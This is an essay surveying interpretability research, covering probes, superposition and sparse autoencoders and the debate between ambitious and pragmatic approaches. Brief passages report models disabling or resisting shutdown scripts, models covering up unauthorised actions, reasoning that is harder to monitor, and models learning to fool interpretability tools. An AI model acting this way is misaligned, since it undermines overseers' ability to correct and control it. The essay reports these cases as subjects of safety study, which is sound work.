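# Using interpretability research to understand, learn from and design AI systems

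## What interpretability research works on and what it is for

Interpretability research examines the internals of trained neural networks to find out what they represent and compute. A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers. A training procedure, rather than a programmer, sets those numbers. Language models such as ChatGPT and Claude are neural networks, as are the models that predict protein shapes and the strongest Go programs. Interpretability researchers want to understand why a model behaves as it does, to discover things from it that people do not know, and to choose what it learns.

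Interpretability research exists because developers can build an AI system without knowing how it works. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei notes that a character in a video game says a line because a programmer wrote it in, but no one can give that sort of explanation for a sentence in a chatbot's summary of a financial document. Developers choose the overall shape of the network, the data and the training procedure. As Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) put it in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, people specify how models learn "but not what they learn". Developers don't need to find out what a model has learned, since it works just as well if nobody knows how. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) mention a small model that learned modular addition (addition that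 wraps round, as hours do on a clock). It used a method built on Fourier transforms, where a person would add and carry, and researchers worked this out only afterwards.

### The parts of a network

Suppose a small network has to tell whether a photograph shows a car. One of its layers contains two neurons, one that responds to wheels and one that responds to windows. A neuron is a single unit that puts out a number, its activation. For a photograph of a car, say the wheel neuron's activation is 2 and the window neuron's is 1. A "car" neuron in the next layer multiplies each of these by a weight, adds up the results together with a constant, and replaces any negative total with zero. If the weights are 0.8 and 0.5 and the constant is −1, its activation is

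0.8 × 2 + 0.5 × 1 − 1 = 1.1

The right answer is 1 for a car and 0 for anything else, so this is close. But for a bicycle, which has wheels and no windows, the same sum gives 0.8 × 2 − 1 = 0.6.

Training adjusts the weights using gradients. The developer picks a measure of error, for instance the square of the gap between the activation and the right answer, which for the bicycle is 0.36. The gradient lists the rate at which this error would change if each weight or the constant rose slightly. Here the rate is 2.4 for the wheel weight, 1.2 for the constant, and 0 for the window weight, because the window neuron was inactive. The training program then subtracts a small fraction of each rate from the corresponding number. If that fraction is one tenth, the wheel weight falls to 0.56 and the constant to −1.12, and the response to the bicycle drops to zero. The response to the car also drops,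 from 1.1 to 0.5, so training on the next photograph of a car partly reverses these changes. If the two photographs keep alternating, the window weight climbs towards 1, and the network eventually gives 1 for the car and 0 for the bicycle.

Training produced the value 0.56 without anyone choosing it. Other numbers would have worked as well, such as a wheel weight of 0.3 with a constant of −0.6, and which numbers training produces depends on the weights' starting values. The finished network also has a fault that no test on cars and bicycles would reveal. If a photograph of a house produces a window activation of 3 and no wheel activation, the car neuron's activation is 1.88, even though the photograph contains no car. Anyone who reads the weights can predict this mistake without testing the network on a photograph of a house.

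Reading the weights is easy here only because the neurons came with names. In a real network the neurons have no names, and there may be billions of weights. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) read weights by hand in InceptionV1, an early image-recognition network from Google, and found a car detector that the network assembles from wheel and window detectors. In that network a grid of weights connects two neurons, with one weight for each relative position, so the car detector can respond specifically to wheels in the lower part of its view.

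A layer's activations form a list of numbers, which is (2, 1) for the car photograph. The list gives the coordinates of a point in a space with one dimension for each neuron. A direction in that space is a fixed weighted combination of activations, such as 0.6 × wheel + 0.8 × window, which comes to 2 for the car and 1.2 for the bicycle. A feature is a property of the input, or of the model's own processing, that the activations represent. Researchers care about directions because a feature often has no neuron to itself. Olah and colleagues found one neuron in InceptionV1 that responded to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that networks store more features than they have neurons by letting directions overlap. Cammarata, who was one of those colleagues, now thinks that he and others misread such neurons (*Neural Networks Are Already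 Clean*, 2026).

Researchers can also use gradients to measure how an output changes with an activation, rather than how the error changes with a weight. This lets them estimate how much each internal part contributed to an answer, which is called attribution.

### Stages of training

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each layer computes a list of activations for every position, and the last layer produces a probability for every token that might come next. Developers usually train such a model in several stages, all of which adjust the same weights.

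In pretraining, the model predicts the next token across an enormous body of text, and training raises the probability of the token that actually came next. The resulting model can continue almost any document but does not reliably follow instructions. Supervised fine-tuning trains it in the same way on a much smaller set of example responses that show the behaviour the developers want. Preference training then uses pairs of responses to the same request, one marked as chosen and one as rejected, and makes the chosen response more probable relative to the rejected one. Finally, in reinforcement learning, the model writes its own responses, a grader scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The grader may be a program that runs the model's code, a known answer to a mathematics problem, or a second model that imitates human judgements. The order and number of stages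 vary between developers, and some people count preference training as a kind of reinforcement learning.

In the later stages of training, a pair of responses shows which one is better but not why. If the chosen responses in a dataset tend to be both more accurate and more flattering, training can strengthen both habits, and the developers may notice only the first. Something similar happened in April 2025, when an update to ChatGPT made it flatter users excessively and encourage impulsive decisions. Goodfire's *On Optimism for Interpretability* (2025) recounts that OpenAI's expert testers had felt before the release that something was off, but the company had no tool to diagnose the problem, which became clear only when users reported it. Goodfire sells interpretability tools, so it has a reason to tell the story this way. Still, it is a fair example of developers who could see every weight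 they had changed but did not know how those changes had affected the model's behavior.

### Three aims, and what would count as success

A claim to understand why a model behaves as it does needs a harder test than explaining behaviour already seen, because plausible explanations are easy to invent afterwards. Sharkey and colleagues define understanding as the ability to use knowledge of a network's mechanisms to predict its behaviour successfully, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve some other practical goal with it. The house in the toy example is a prediction of this kind. Olah and colleagues tested predictions about a real network, InceptionV1, in which some neurons seemed to detect curves. They generated artificial curves at many angles and checked that each neuron fired only near its own angle. Then they set weights by hand, following their account of how the detector worked, and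 got neurons that behaved much like the originals. They concede that the neurons might also have some rare second trigger, which the method can't entirely rule out.

The practical case for this aim is that black-box methods, which use only a model's inputs and outputs, may miss some behaviour. Amodei compares testing a model for deception by talking to it with asking someone whether they are a terrorist, where the answer has some value, but not much. He also says that opaque models can't be used for mortgage decisions because the law requires an explanation. Estimates of the field's progress vary. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that less than 0.01% of the best models' inner workings are understood, according to the news report *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026). That figure can only be a rough judgement, since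 the field has no agreed unit for measuring understanding.

Learning from a model is a different goal, because the result is a claim about proteins, chess or disease. It succeeds when people learn a fact they did not have before, and confirming that fact takes evidence from outside the model, such as an experiment, a proof, or a player who improves after being taught it. Sharkey and colleagues argue that if an AI system outperforms every tool humans have designed in some scientific field, it presumably represents something about the world that nobody yet knows. The argument is reasonable but incomplete, because a model can also do well by exploiting quirks of its data. The same review describes image models that recognise a fish by the fingers of the fisherman holding it, and studying that feature would teach people about photographs rather than fish. *Zoom In* gives a small early example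 of learning something new from a model. It describes neurons that respond to fine texture on one side and coarse or blurred texture on the other, which seem to help the network find the edges of objects against an out-of-focus background. The researchers had not thought of this as a visual feature until they found the network using it.

The remaining aim is to decide what a model learns, which succeeds if the trained model has the properties its makers chose. The makers would need to show that those properties hold on inputs outside the training data and that the model kept its other abilities. They would also need some evidence that a simpler method would not have done the same job. Goodfire calls its version of this aim intentional design, which means using interpretability to choose what a model learns from each training example.

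Sharkey and colleagues use a definition that counts improved network design as a form of understanding. It seems better to consider the aims separately when weighing results, because evidence that a result serves one aim is often not evidence that it serves another. For example, developers can remove an unwanted behavior by retraining a model on different data without finding the mechanism behind it, and a researcher who correctly explains the behavior may not know how to remove it.

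### Where the aims came from

People looked inside neural networks long before anyone stated these aims together. Barez and colleagues trace this history back to 1969, when Minsky and Papert studied which functions particular kinds of network could represent, and include Geoffrey Hinton's 1986 work on how networks spread a concept over many units. In 2014, Zeiler and Fergus showed that the early layers of an image network detected edges and the deeper layers detected more complicated patterns. Within two years, others had found single neurons in text models that tracked quotation marks, brackets and the length of a line.

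All three aims had appeared together by 2019, in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (Hubinger, 2019), a blog post by the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger. The post lists four uses that Olah, then head of an interpretability team at OpenAI, saw for the work, in his order of importance. The first is auditing a model before release. To practise, one researcher would tamper with a network, perhaps so that it labelled any picture containing both a dog and a cat as a rifle, and a colleague would have to find the change using only interpretability tools. The second is "deliberate design", in which engineers improve models by understanding why they work instead of trying things until a benchmark score rises. The third is giving a model feedback during training on how it reached its answer as well as on the answer itself. Olah and his co-authors had already recognised a danger in this kind of feedback,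 which is that a model trained to look good through an interpretability tool may learn to fool the people using it.

The last use was microscope AI. Most plans for advanced AI assume either an agent, which acts in the world, or an oracle, which answers questions. With a microscope, people would train a model to predict some data, never deploy it to act, and examine its internals to find out what it had learned, then use that knowledge to make their own decisions. Olah's example was Google Translate, which normally outputs translations. The microscope version would be an interface to all the linguistic knowledge inside it. Olah thought this approach would be safer because systems trained to act were open to a much wider range of accidents. In a comment under the post, Olah confirmed the summary, credited Shan Carter and Michael Nielsen with much of the thinking behind the idea, and said that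 Nick Cammarata had coined the term.

Olah did not expect microscopes to compete with agents, and put most of his hope in the other uses. He also guessed that a model's concepts become clearer to people as the model improves, up to about human level, and then stay crisp but become more alien. If so, the models people could learn the most from will also be the hardest for them to understand. Daniel Filan, reviewing the post later in the same comments, noted that Go players had changed their openings by copying programs stronger than any human, but he knew of no new Go knowledge that had come from looking inside one.

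*Zoom In* appeared in March 2020 and turned the outlook into a research programme. It proposed, as speculation, that features are the basic units of networks and correspond to directions, that weights connect features into "circuits" that people can read as algorithms, and that similar features and circuits form in different models. Olah and Amodei then left OpenAI to help found Anthropic, where the work moved to language models. Progress slowed because most neurons in those models responded to several unrelated things. It picked up again with sparse autoencoders, separate networks trained to express activations as sums of a few features from a large learned set.

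By the time *The Urgency of Interpretability* was published, safety and the first aim were getting most of the attention. Amodei wanted an "MRI for AI", a check-up that would probably catch deception, power-seeking and many other faults in a state-of-the-art model. He thought the field would achieve this within five to ten years. Anthropic had an earlier target of interpretability that "can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027, which would not require understanding a model completely.

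Goodfire, founded in 2024, combined the three aims again. Its company page says it uses interpretability "to understand, learn from, and design AI systems", and gives its mission as building safe and powerful AI by understanding it as well as scaling it up. When it raised $150 million in 2026, it named intentional design and scientific discovery as two main uses for its platform. Scientific discovery is close to microscope AI, and Goodfire's *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI* (2026) describes using interpretability tools as microscopes. But Goodfire's version leaves out Olah's safety argument, because he proposed microscope AI as an alternative to building agents and Goodfire offers its tools to people who build them.

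### Who does the work

The field is small. In 2025 Goodfire's chief executive, Eric Ho, guessed in Goodfire's essay that fewer than 150 people in the world worked on interpretability full time. Anthropic has a dedicated team, which introduces its papers in the *Transformer Circuits Thread* by saying that nobody really knows how modern language models work internally. Google DeepMind has a team led by Neel Nanda, whose talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* describes a turn towards safety problems that researchers can test on today's models. OpenAI has a group too. The two surveys list researchers from outside the big laboratories, at universities (including Oxford, MIT, Harvard, Northeastern and Tel Aviv) and at non-profit groups such as EleutherAI and FAR AI.

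Goodfire is the clearest example of a company that sells interpretability work. It deploys its platform with customers and lists the Mayo Clinic, Microsoft and the biology research organisation Arc Institute as partners. Its 2026 funding round valued it at $1.25 billion. Anthropic also has a commercial interest. Amodei wrote that Anthropic would try to use interpretability to gain a unique advantage with customers who need explanations for decisions, and Goodfire's *Announcing our $50M Series A* lists Anthropic as an investor.

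The same firms increasingly assess each other's models. In November 2026 OpenAI announced, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, that Goodfire, Apollo Research, METR and Transluce would work on its premises to assess its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring. The rules for the assessments include disclosure of conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods. OpenAI had also looked into buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, according to The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI 'Thinks'* (2026).

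## Choosing a question and a measure of success

Before picking a method, a researcher has to decide how much of a model to explain. Someone who wants to understand a network's whole mechanism may spend years on small models, while a researcher trying to stop a chatbot from deceiving its users may be content to find one direction in the activations that changes whether it deceives them, without learning why. Researchers disagree about which goal is the better use of their time, and some critics doubt that anyone can explain a large model completely.

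### Complete understanding

Mechanistic interpretability originally meant reverse engineering a network by working out the algorithm it runs from its weights and activations, much as a programmer might reconstruct the source code of a finished program. Anthropic's team pursued this for years. In *Interpretability Dreams*, Olah (2023) described the team's work on superposition as a foundation, and hoped that other problems, especially the size of real models, would become manageable once it was in place.

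In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, OpenAI's Leo Gao (2025) gives two reasons for trying to understand a model's whole mechanism. One is based on an analogy with debugging software. A programmer who adds print statements to a faulty program learns a little from each run and can easily misunderstand the problem. A debugger shows the program's internal state directly, so the programmer sees many wrong assumptions at once. Gao expects mechanistic understanding to help in the same way when outward behaviour can't distinguish between two explanations, for example when a model may be scheming (hiding its real aims from its developers).

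Gao's other reason is that future systems will probably look very different from today's. Developers who know why a safety measure works can tell which changes would break it. Otherwise, it can stop working without warning.

Gao also thinks the ambitious programme can measure its progress, even without a precise definition of full understanding. To check an explanation of a feature, researchers predict the feature's activations from the explanation alone and substitute the predictions for the real values in the model. If the explanation is right, the model should perform as well as before. To check a circuit that supposedly produces some behaviour, they overwrite the activations outside it and see whether the behaviour persists. Causal scrubbing is a stricter version that swaps in activations from other inputs wherever the explanation implies that the swap makes no difference. Every existing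 method scores zero on the strictest tests, so researchers use weaker ones.

As evidence of progress, Gao compares the team's recent results with a well-known circuit from 2022 that explained one simple behaviour of a language model. It contained more than two dozen attention heads (parts that carry information between positions in the text), each with 64 channels, and left out the other main component of each layer. Gao's team can now explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. But the team did this by training new models designed to be easier to interpret, so the two results aren't strictly comparable. Gao guesses that the techniques will extend to existing models. One goal is an interpretable version of GPT-1, OpenAI's 2018 language model, which is still very far from the models people worry about.

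Researchers had found almost no interpretable neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1. Cammarata reports that after ordinary improvements to the architecture, with the same model size and training data, 99–100% of the neurons in that layer are easy to interpret. If this is right, understanding a network is easier than it looked, but Cammarata offers it as a working hypothesis, and knowing what each neuron responds to is only part of knowing what the network computes.

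### The sceptical case

Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, argue that years of effort have failed to provide insight into how AI systems behave. They blame the field's basic assumption that people can understand such complex systems by breaking them down into mechanisms. Their article in AI Frontiers opens with Google DeepMind researchers' decision in March 2025 to give less priority to sparse autoencoders, previously their leading approach. They contrast this decision with the optimism of Amodei, who published his forecast of an "MRI for AI" a month later.

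A commenter under Gao's post expands on the problem of complexity. If full understanding means that a person can answer any question about a model, nobody will achieve it, because the model has absorbed more detail about the world than a person can hold. A weaker standard would let the person take as long as necessary and look only at the parts that matter for one question. But to be certain of the answer, they would still have to show that nothing elsewhere in the model overturns it, so they would have to deal with all the detail again. They could settle for a strong argument instead of a proof, but when a researcher disables one part of a network to learn what it does, other parts often compensate, which makes the result misleading. The commenter adds that work that has lowered its standard this far is hardly ambitious interpretability any more.

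This is a strong argument against certainty but a weaker one against doing the research. The commenter still wants people to pursue the research because it may produce new tools and its results are more likely to apply to very different systems. Gao concedes that complete understanding may be impossible but defends pursuing it as a big bet with a big payoff.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has a version of the ambitious programme that does not need a person to understand the explanation. If a model does something catastrophic once in a million conversations, a test of 10,000 conversations has a 99% chance of missing it. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (Winer, 2026) describes a plan to detect structure as training adds it to the model, and to use that structure to improve a program that estimates how often the model will fail. Developers would then train the model to lower the estimate,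 even if they had never seen a failure. ARC measures success by the Matching Sampling Principle, under which, roughly, an estimate from the network's structure should be as accurate as one from running the network on random inputs, for a similar amount of computation. This measure is unusually clear, but the full pipeline is still a hope, and Winer lists ingredients that it needs first.

Stanford's *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* lists cases where interpretability contributed to the progress of AI, in reply to another objection from sceptics, that it has contributed little. Zeiler and Fergus used an attribution method to find the best image classifier of its time. The discovery of induction heads, attention heads that continue a pattern from earlier in the text, led to better state space models, an alternative to the usual design of language models. Work on "register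 tokens" improved image models. These cases suggest that the field has been useful, but they don't support complete reverse engineering as a goal, since a partial finding was enough in each case.

### The pragmatic position

In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) draw that lesson for their own team at Google DeepMind. They agree with the sceptics that ambitious work has been disappointing and that near-complete reverse engineering still looks far out of reach. They think networks have a long tail of messy rules of thumb that nobody has made much progress in understanding, but also some legible structure, which shows the main factors behind a behaviour and is enough for useful work.

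Nanda and colleagues recommend starting a project from a "North Star", a goal that would help advanced AI go well if someone achieved it. Since the systems researchers care about mostly don't exist yet, they then choose a proxy task with an objective result that they can attempt on today's models. They can judge a proxy task by asking whether success on it would convince them that they were closer to the goal. For instance, if the goal is to find hidden aims in future systems, one team can train a hidden aim into a model and challenge another team to discover it. Nanda and colleagues point out that in the best-known version of this task, the investigators had a dataset that included some of the suspicious training documents, so they could make a lot of progress with a good search tool and no understanding of the model.

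Their case for proxy tasks comes largely from their own mistakes. They spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and measured success by how accurately a given number of features could reproduce the model's activations. The accuracy improved, but they couldn't say how much was enough or what they could do with it. They learned more from practical tasks, and the autoencoders did poorly on several of them.

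The other half of the advice is to try easy methods first, such as changing the prompt, reading the model's written reasoning, or training a probe. In one of the team's studies, Gemini 2.5 Pro worked through mathematics problems on a computer that was due to shut down before the model had finished, and the model sometimes disabled the shutdown script. This looked like self-preservation, but when the researchers read the model's written reasoning, they found that it was confused about which instruction took priority. When they changed the prompt to give shutdown priority over everything else, the model always complied, so they did not examine its activations. Palisade, another research group, later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted even with the clearer prompt. The explanation therefore holds for the model the team tested, but perhaps not for others.

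Nanda and colleagues allow curiosity-driven exploration, but want researchers to limit it to a fixed period, ideally about two weeks, and then find an objective test of what they found. They note that Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic works more loosely, exploring an interesting behaviour by whatever means seem promising and using objective tasks mainly as a final check. One of the team's projects began with the question "What is the Assistant?" and had no clear goal for a month or two before it produced something testable. Nanda and colleagues think this freedom suits a team with good judgement and early access to new models, and they don't expect most of their readers to have both.

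Much of the criticism concerns Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people optimise for it. This is the main reservation in *Balancing rigor and utility*, a review that broadly endorses the pragmatic approach. Nanda and colleagues raise it themselves, with the example of a lie detector that catches only models that write "I should lie now". It would do very well on a test made of such cases but miss real strategic deception. They suggest continuing to look for ways in which progress on the task could fail to be progress towards the goal, and changing the task when that happens. Yogesh, in *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, thinks the compromise itself is unstable: "Either commit to understanding the machine or commit to moving the metric." That seems too strong, because accuracy in predicting what a model will do next is both a metric and a good test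 of understanding.

A harder objection, from another commenter under Gao's post, is that using a partial signal to correct a model gives the model an incentive to hide whatever the signal detects. A deeper explanation might be more reliable when used this way, and would help developers fix the cause of the problem. No one has shown this for a large model, but it is a reason to keep some people working on the ambitious programme even if other methods beat it on all of today's tasks.

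Others worry that a focus on near-term benefits could harm science. A commenter under the pragmatic post doubts that Newton or Darwin could have said in advance how their theories would change the world. Nanda and colleagues accept that undirected work may produce the largest breakthroughs and want part of the field to do it. They argue only that the next researcher choosing an approach should probably be more pragmatic, because most already prefer curiosity-driven work. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025) estimates that the pragmatic approach has 30 to 60 full-time staff. If Goodfire's guess of fewer than 150 people in the whole field is about right, pragmatists may well have been a minority, although both figures are rough.

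### Anthropic's change of priorities

On December 3, 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team announced that it had also moved in the pragmatic direction. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team used to focus mainly on a long-term effort to understand networks fully by decomposing them into interpretable components. Over the previous year, it shifted towards work that is likely to help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It now concentrates on detecting misaligned thinking that a model does not put into words and on finding the root causes of unwanted behaviour. It also continues basic research on how models think and generalise.

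One reason for the change is that reading a model's outputs and written reasoning may be getting less reliable. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. If more of the thinking happens only in the activations, developers will need monitors that examine activations directly. Lindsey also cites growing demand for investigations after models attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up unauthorised actions. Developers also want to anticipate how training will shape a model's later behaviour.

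These reasons are mostly about urgency, and they don't show that complete understanding is impossible. They also make the pragmatic advice harder to follow. The Gemini study was quick because the model's confusion was visible in its written reasoning. The same easy method might find nothing on a model that writes down less of its reasoning.

### Setting a test before starting

A claim that interpretability is useful needs a test that it could fail. Before the first experiment, it helps to write down the claim, the decision it would inform, the simplest rival methods, the data to hold back, and the result that would refute the claim.

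Suppose an insurer runs a chatbot that answers customers' questions about their policies. About one answer in ten is wrong, and staff have time to check one in ten before it goes out. An engineer suspects that the model's activations look different when it makes something up, and wants to train a probe to choose which answers the staff check.

The engineer claims that staff will catch more wrong answers if the probe chooses which answers they check than if any simpler method does. "The model knows when it is making things up" would be too vague, because almost any result would fit it. The engineer's claim also follows the advice of Nanda and colleagues not to state a result purely in the terms of interpretability. A claim that some feature represents uncertainty would not help the insurer decide whether to use the probe.

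The insurer will install the probe if the claim holds and use the best of the simpler methods if it doesn't. If the insurer would do the same thing either way, the test isn't worth running.

The engineer chooses three baselines. The first is to prompt the chatbot to rate its confidence, then check the answers with the lowest scores. In the second, another model reads the chatbot's written reasoning and picks out suspicious answers. For the third, the engineer fine-tunes a copy of the chatbot's model to label answers as right or wrong, using the same examples that train the probe. Each baseline should get as much effort as the probe, since a carelessly written prompt is easy to beat. The engineer should also repeat the comparison when the insurer changes models, because the new model may write down less of its reasoning.

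Staff check 9,000 past answers. The engineer uses 6,000 to train the probe and adjust the baselines, and holds out the other 3,000, of which 300 are wrong, until the end. The held-out answers all concern pet and travel insurance, which do not appear in the other 6,000. If the engineer split the answers at random, the probe might do well just by learning that questions about dental cover often go wrong.

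**What would refute the claim.** Each method will choose 300 of the 3,000 answers for checking. The engineer decides to reject the claim unless the probe catches at least 30 more wrong answers than the best baseline. A smaller gain wouldn't justify the work of installing the probe, and a gap of 30 would rarely occur by chance.

Say the results are these:

| How the 300 answers were chosen | Wrong answers caught, out of 300 |
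|---|---|
| At random (expected) | 30 |
| The chatbot's stated confidence | 120 |
| A second model reading the written reasoning | 135 |
| The fine-tuned copy | 165 |
| The probe | 171 |

The probe beats the fine-tuned copy by only 6, so the claim fails. Without the copy in the comparison, the probe would have won by 36 and passed. Even the lead of 6 may be luck. Suppose the probe caught 40 wrong answers that the copy missed, and the copy caught 34 that the probe missed. If the two methods were equally good, each of these 74 answers was as likely to be caught by one as by the other, and the gap would typically vary by about √74, or 8.6.

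The engineer may now want to report that the probe is as accurate as the fine-tuned copy and needs much less computation, since it reuses activations that the chatbot has already computed. This could well be true, but the engineer would be choosing the claim after seeing the results, which are also compatible with a probe that catches about ten fewer wrong answers than the copy. To test the claim, the engineer would have to decide how large a shortfall the insurer could accept and collect a fresh set of answers.

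## Finding what a model represents

The insurer's engineer knew what to look for and had thousands of labelled answers. In that situation, a probe is usually the right way to read a model's activations. Researchers who don't know in advance what a model represents can find candidates by training a sparse autoencoder (SAE), studying neurons one at a time, or training a second model to describe activations in words.

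### Probes

To train a probe, a researcher picks a layer and a position in the text, such as the last token of each answer, runs the model on the labelled examples and records the activations there. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight, adds the results and a constant together, and turns the total into a probability. Training sets these weights the same way as the car neuron's. The researcher then tests the probe on held-out examples, and usually tries several layers, because a property that is hard to read early in the network may be easy to read in the middle.

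The difference of means is even simpler. Suppose two activations average (3, 2) over the wrong answers and (1, 3) over the right ones. Subtracting the second average from the first gives the direction (2, −1), so the score of a new answer is twice its first activation minus its second. The point midway between the averages, (2, 2.5), scores 1.5, a natural threshold. An answer with activations (3, 1) scores 5, which is above the threshold, so the engineer would send it to be checked.

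The difference of means has no settings to tune and works with few examples, but it doesn't account for how much each activation varies within a group. If the first activation also varies with answer length, training a probe can reduce the weight on that activation, while the difference of means leaves it at full weight. With either method, labelling the examples takes the most effort. Running the probe takes only a few thousand multiplications per token, compared with billions for the model itself.

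A probe can score well by memorising labels, even if the model doesn't represent them. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) gave each word in a vocabulary a random label and trained probes to predict the labels. The model couldn't have represented these random labels, so a probe that predicted them must have memorised them. Some popular probes did well on this control, which made their accuracy on real grammatical labels weak evidence about what the model represents.

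Even a sound probing result shows only that the information is present, and the model may not use it. Suppose training had left the car neuron with a weight of zero for windows. A probe on the layer below could still detect windows in a photograph perfectly, but the window activation would have no effect on the answer. The same thing happens in language models. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2021) trained models on tasks where a grammatical property such as tense could not help, and probes could still detect the property in the activations.

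Whether this matters depends on the purpose. The insurer and a developer who uses a probe to flag cheating during training only need a signal that correlates with what they want to detect. But someone who concludes that a model is lying because a probe can read the truth from its activations is claiming that the model uses that information. To support that claim, they would have to change the activations and see whether the answer changes.

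### A worked example of superposition

A probe finds a direction for a property the researcher has already named. Listing everything a model represents is harder, especially if its features outnumber its neurons.

Suppose a layer with two neurons has to represent three properties of a text: whether it is in French, whether it is about football, and whether it is about tax. The two activations are the coordinates of a point on a plane, and the network can give each property a direction on that plane, with the three directions 120 degrees apart. French is (1, 0), football is (−0.5, 0.87) and tax is (−0.5, −0.87), each with length 1. A text's activations are the sum of the directions for the properties it has. We can read a property back by multiplying each activation by the matching number in that property's direction and adding the results.

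| Properties of the text | Activations | French reads | Football reads | Tax reads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | (1, 0) | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| French and football | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| All three | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If a text has one of the properties, setting the negative readings to zero recovers it exactly. If it has two, both show up at half strength. If it has all three, the directions cancel and the text looks the same as one with none.

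The arrangement therefore works only if the properties rarely occur together. If each occurs independently in one text in a hundred, about 3% of texts have at least one of them, and only about 1% of those have more than one. The network gains a third feature and makes only occasional mistakes. A real layer, with thousands of neurons, has room for far more directions that are almost at right angles, and any two of them interfere much less.

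Neither neuron in the example represents a single property. The first is positive for French and negative for both football and tax, so a researcher who looked at it alone would find a confusing mixture of the three.

### Sparse autoencoders

An SAE looks for directions like these without labels. Its encoder takes the list of activations, x, and computes a much longer list of feature activations, f:

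f = ReLU(W_enc(x − b) + c)

Here W_enc is a grid of learned weights, b and c are lists of learned constants, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The decoder then rebuilds the activations:

x̂ = W_dec f + b

Each column of W_dec is one feature's direction, which training keeps at length 1. Training adjusts all these numbers to make the following total small:

|x − x̂|² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + …)

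The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a charge on every feature in use, and λ sets the price.

The penalty on total feature strength leads training towards features that match the properties. An SAE with features for French, football and tax can exactly rebuild the activations for any text with one of these properties, using one feature at strength 1. An SAE whose four features point right, left, up and down can also rebuild them exactly, but for football it needs 0.5 of "left" and 0.87 of "up", a total of 1.37. Its total averages 1.24 over the three properties, compared with 1 for the first SAE, so the penalty favours the first.

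The same arithmetic often makes a feature miss texts it should detect. If many of the texts are in French and about football, the SAE can add a fourth feature for the combination, so that one feature is active instead of two. The "French" feature then doesn't activate on those texts, and a researcher who relies on it to find French will miss them. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin et al., 2024) calls this absorption and gives the example of a feature that appeared to detect words beginning with S but failed on "short", which had its own feature. An SAE with more features also tends to split broad features into narrower ones, so the number of features a model seems to have depends partly on the researcher's settings.

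Real SAEs also lose part of the activations they reconstruct. Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, trained an SAE with 16 million features on GPT-4's activations. When they replaced the original activations with the SAE's reconstruction, GPT-4 predicted text about as well as a model trained with 10% of its computation. Nobody knows whether the missing part is noise or includes things a safety researcher would want to find.

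SAEs take a lot of computation to train, because each one covers one place in one model and needs activations from billions of tokens. Google DeepMind trained more than 400 of them for Gemma Scope, a public collection released in 2024, using over a fifth of the computation that went into training GPT-3.

Each feature is at first identified only by a number. To label one, researchers collect the texts on which it is most active and ask a language model to describe what they have in common. A second language model then uses the description to predict where the feature will be active in other texts, and researchers score the description by how accurate the predictions are. Researchers can label millions of features this way, but the method favours the strongest activations. A label can fit these perfectly and still be wrong about the weaker ones, which are much more common.

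### Testing SAEs against simpler methods

By 2025 researchers had found many appealing SAE features but had little evidence that SAEs did anything better than simpler tools. *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks* (Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) tested them on a practical task, recognising harmful requests. The team trained probes for this task and tested them on requests unlike the training data, including jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get round a model's safeguards. A linear probe on the original activations was nearly perfect. Probes limited to a few SAE features fitted the training data but did clearly worse on the unfamiliar requests. A linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction also did worse than one on the original activations, so the SAE had lost information that the task needed. These results led the team to give SAEs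 less priority.

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) tested SAE probes more broadly, on 113 classification datasets. The researchers chose conditions in which a list of meaningful features ought to help: few labels, one class much rarer than the other, some wrong labels, or test data that differed from the training data. SAE probes beat the other methods on some datasets, but choosing the best method for each dataset by its validation score gave no better results overall when SAE probes were among the options. SAEs also seemed promising at first for uses such as finding mislabelled data, but simple baselines gave similar results.

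Both studies gave the probes labels, and probes work best when labels are available. SAEs are meant for cases where researchers have no labels because nobody knows what to look for, as when biologists search a protein model for unfamiliar features. The evidence that SAEs are useful in such cases is mostly that people can make sense of the features, and another group of experiments weakens that evidence.

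In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on language models and on copies of those models with random weights. Automatic labelling gave similar scores to the features from both, even though the random copies had learned nothing. A random network still produces different activations for different words, so an SAE can find a feature that is active only on the word "Tuesday", and a label for that feature will predict very well when it is active. The structure that such a feature captures comes from the text. A high labelling score is therefore poor evidence that a feature reflects anything the model learned, unless the researcher has run the same procedure on a random network and got a lower score.

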